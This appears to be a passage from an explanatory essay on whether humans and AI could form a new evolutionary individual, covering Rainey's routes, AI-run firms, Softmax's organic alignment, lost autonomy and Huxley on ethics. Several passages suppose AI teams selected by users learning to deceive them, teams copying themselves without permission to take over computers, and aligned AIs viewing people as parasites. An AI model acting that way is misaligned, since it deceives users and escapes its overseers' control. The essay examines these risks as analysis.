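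Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sets stricter conditions for calling such a combination a new individual. He calls a transition "autogenic" when a lineage produces the new component itself, as people produce AI, and describes three routes by which this might happen.

| Route | What the AI does | Whether the human–AI whole reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | Coordinates people and improves through retraining, but has no offspring | No, though the AI affects which people do well |
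| Replicating AI | Forms lineages of its own that become tied to human ones | Yes, if people and AIs come to reproduce together |
| Inherited AI | Passes from parents to children under a stable rule | Yes |

Today's language models broadly fit the first row, as does the worldwide system in the 2025 paper. Rainey places such arrangements largely outside full Darwinian individuality because the combination of people and AI has no offspring. They would come closer if institutions allowed people to have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems. A single worldwide combination would also have no rivals, so natural selection could not adapt it as a whole. Many biologists doubt that selection could have adapted the Earth for the same reason.

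### Firms that have offspring

Companies compete, but they hardly evolve, because a spin-off resembles its parent company only loosely. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in portable AI systems, its owners could copy these to a new place, hire new people, and have a second firm much like the first. In the breeder's equation, the response to selection is proportional to heritability, so if heritability among firms rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the same amount of competition would change firms nine times as much in each generation.

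In the conference abstract *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, which presents preliminary results, Schönfeldt argues that firms made up of people and AI agents could start a transition without anyone intending it. The firms would have to form lines of parents and offspring, and give their people and AI agents advantages they could not get outside the firm.

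Human employees would make poor partners in a transition of this kind. They have children outside the firm, and each new firm can hire strangers, so a firm's success has little effect on whose children make up the next generation. In this respect, employees are like the root bacteria that each legume takes up from the soil.

Competition among such firms could still change people's working lives. Rainey thinks firms would probably hire, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines and decisions. This could happen within a few years because it would not require genetic change in people.

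### Organic alignment

Some people want to create a new whole on purpose. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded the company Softmax to fuse the goals of people and AIs through what they call organic alignment. According to *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear thinks the same general principles govern the alignment of ant colonies, human teams and the cells of a body.

Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, describes organic alignment as a process in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of the group's flourishing. Liver cells and muscle cells, for example, do different jobs but share the more basic goal of keeping the organism healthy, which Softmax describes as the "we" of the cells becoming an "I".

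Most AI laboratories try to make an AI obey a person or a set of rules. The company Softmax objects that this hierarchical approach fails when the person or the rules are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. Softmax trains AI agents together in simple simulated worlds. It hopes small groups will learn to align and act as larger agents, which can then form still larger groups. If this works at large enough scales, people would eventually join these groups too.

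The comparison with cells leaves out much of what makes cells cooperate. They do so without having learned to value the body's health, and the body starves or kills many that misbehave. Bodies are therefore as good an example of controlling the parts as of giving them a shared goal.

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. In *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, he says its failures look like cancer, while failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. Every agent has to keep aligning itself, and any step can go wrong.

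Who joins first also matters. A reader of *Alignment first, intelligence later* objected that organically aligned AIs might come to see people as parasites on the new whole. Softmax's plan to bring people in late could make this worse, because the AIs would already have learned to cooperate without them. Similarly, a patient's immune system will attack a transplanted kidney that is keeping the patient alive, because the kidney's cells are foreign.

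### What the parts give up

Rainey points out that the parts have lost independence in every known major transition. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, which typically have thousands of genes. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 and depend on the nucleus for nearly everything else. Rainey warns that people could likewise end up in an essential but subordinate role, even though they built the AI. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the lineage that starts a transition will be in control afterwards.

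Parts tend to become simpler too. In 2002 the biologist Daniel McShea found that cells from multicellular organisms had, on average, fewer kinds of internal parts than free-living single-celled organisms such as amoebae. He argues that the body takes over tasks such as feeding and defence, so selection removes structures the cell no longer needs. Human red blood cells even lose their nucleus, so they cannot divide.

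Hochberg says in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement that a transition with AI would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But the members of a complex and stable organisation can still live badly, and people might suffer from losing autonomy even though cells presumably do not.

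The new whole might also lack a mind that could benefit. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one. To form a single cognitive individual, a person and an AI would have to maintain and revise shared representations of events. For example, if the person came to remember a meeting differently, the AI's record of it would change, and changes to that record would affect what the person remembered and planned. Shi thinks AI already supports human thinking in simpler ways, but says nobody has demonstrated this deeper integration.

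Depending on others is not always bad. Most people in cities could not grow their own food, but they gain a lot from living among farmers, doctors and builders. Unlike a liver cell, they can also usually leave a job, move away, decide whether to have children, and argue about the rules.

According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer their evolution with AI towards cooperation while keeping human agency. These aims could conflict, because by West and colleagues' definition, people who could still leave, refuse and raise families on their own terms would not have completed a transition.

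### Suppressing competition only among AIs

People could avoid becoming parts of a new whole by suppressing competition among AIs and staying outside as their breeders. The experiment with red and green bacteria suggests this could work, because the researchers selected communities for a colour that was of no use to the bacteria. A company could similarly keep or discard whole teams of AI agents based on how well each team served its users. An agent would then gain nothing by sabotaging its teammates.

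But people outside the whole would face other risks. Gardner's result on group selection implies that groups with almost no internal competition can become very good at whatever makes them spread. If users decide which teams to keep, the teams may become good at helping users or good at deceiving them. If teams can copy themselves without permission, they may become good at taking over computers.

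A company can stop selection among AIs without joining them into a cooperative whole. Exact copies under its control can lack any common purpose, like a thousand pocket calculators. The company can also have different models check one another's work, since copies of one model may share its faults. Keeping the AIs separate would avoid both a powerful union of AIs and a union in which people became the parts, but it would give up whatever the AIs could have gained by working together more closely.

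### From what is natural to what is good

In 1893, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who had defended Darwin's theory for decades, gave a lecture at Oxford called *Evolution and Ethics*. Some of his contemporaries treated the struggle for existence as a guide to how people should live. Huxley answered that a thief or a murderer follows nature just as much as a philanthropist does. He argued that society makes ethical progress by combating what he called the cosmic process, not by imitating it or running away from it. Verdon and his colleague give nearly the opposite advice when they tell people to follow the "will of the universe".

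Huxley also warned against taking "fittest" to mean "best". If the northern hemisphere grew cold again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Bostrom similarly describes futures in which evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating everything people care about.

In an 1894 introduction, Huxley compared society to a garden. A gardener removes weeds and gives the chosen plants space and water, so they hardly have to struggle, but the wild plants return if the gardener stops working. Huxley also saw very little struggle among the members of a beehive, but that peace does not show that the workers have good lives. He imagined a philosophical drone, which does none of the work, admiring the workers' endless toil as pure devotion to duty.

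In 1898 the philosopher John Dewey objected to Huxley's picture of ethics at war with nature. He argued that gardeners are part of nature too, and that they use some natural processes to control others. The criticism is fair, but it also means that selection and people's efforts to restrain it are equally natural, so being natural is no reason to prefer either.

An accelerationist who says that people should let selection run because it is natural leaps from fact to value. So does someone who says that people should suppress selection among AIs because bodies and beehives suppress it. The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Either argument needs the premise that people ought to do what nature does. But nature both lets selection run and suppresses it, so the premise would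 imply that people should do both.

Accelerationists could drop the appeal to nature and argue that more intelligence or faster growth is good in itself. They would then have to explain why it is good even when people are worse off. Their opponents could argue that selection among AIs threatens people's lives and freedom, an objection that doesn't depend on how animals evolved.

Facts about evolution can still affect what people should do, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible. If nothing could suppress selection, it would be pointless to demand that governments try. Genomes and bodies show that suppression is possible in some circumstances, so governments can't refuse on the grounds that it is always impossible. The biological cases also give some idea of what particular arrangements would involve. Someone who values human independence could see the history of mitochondria as a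 reason to oppose a law that ties children to their parents' AI systems, while someone who cared only about how long the whole lasted might see it as a reason to support the law.
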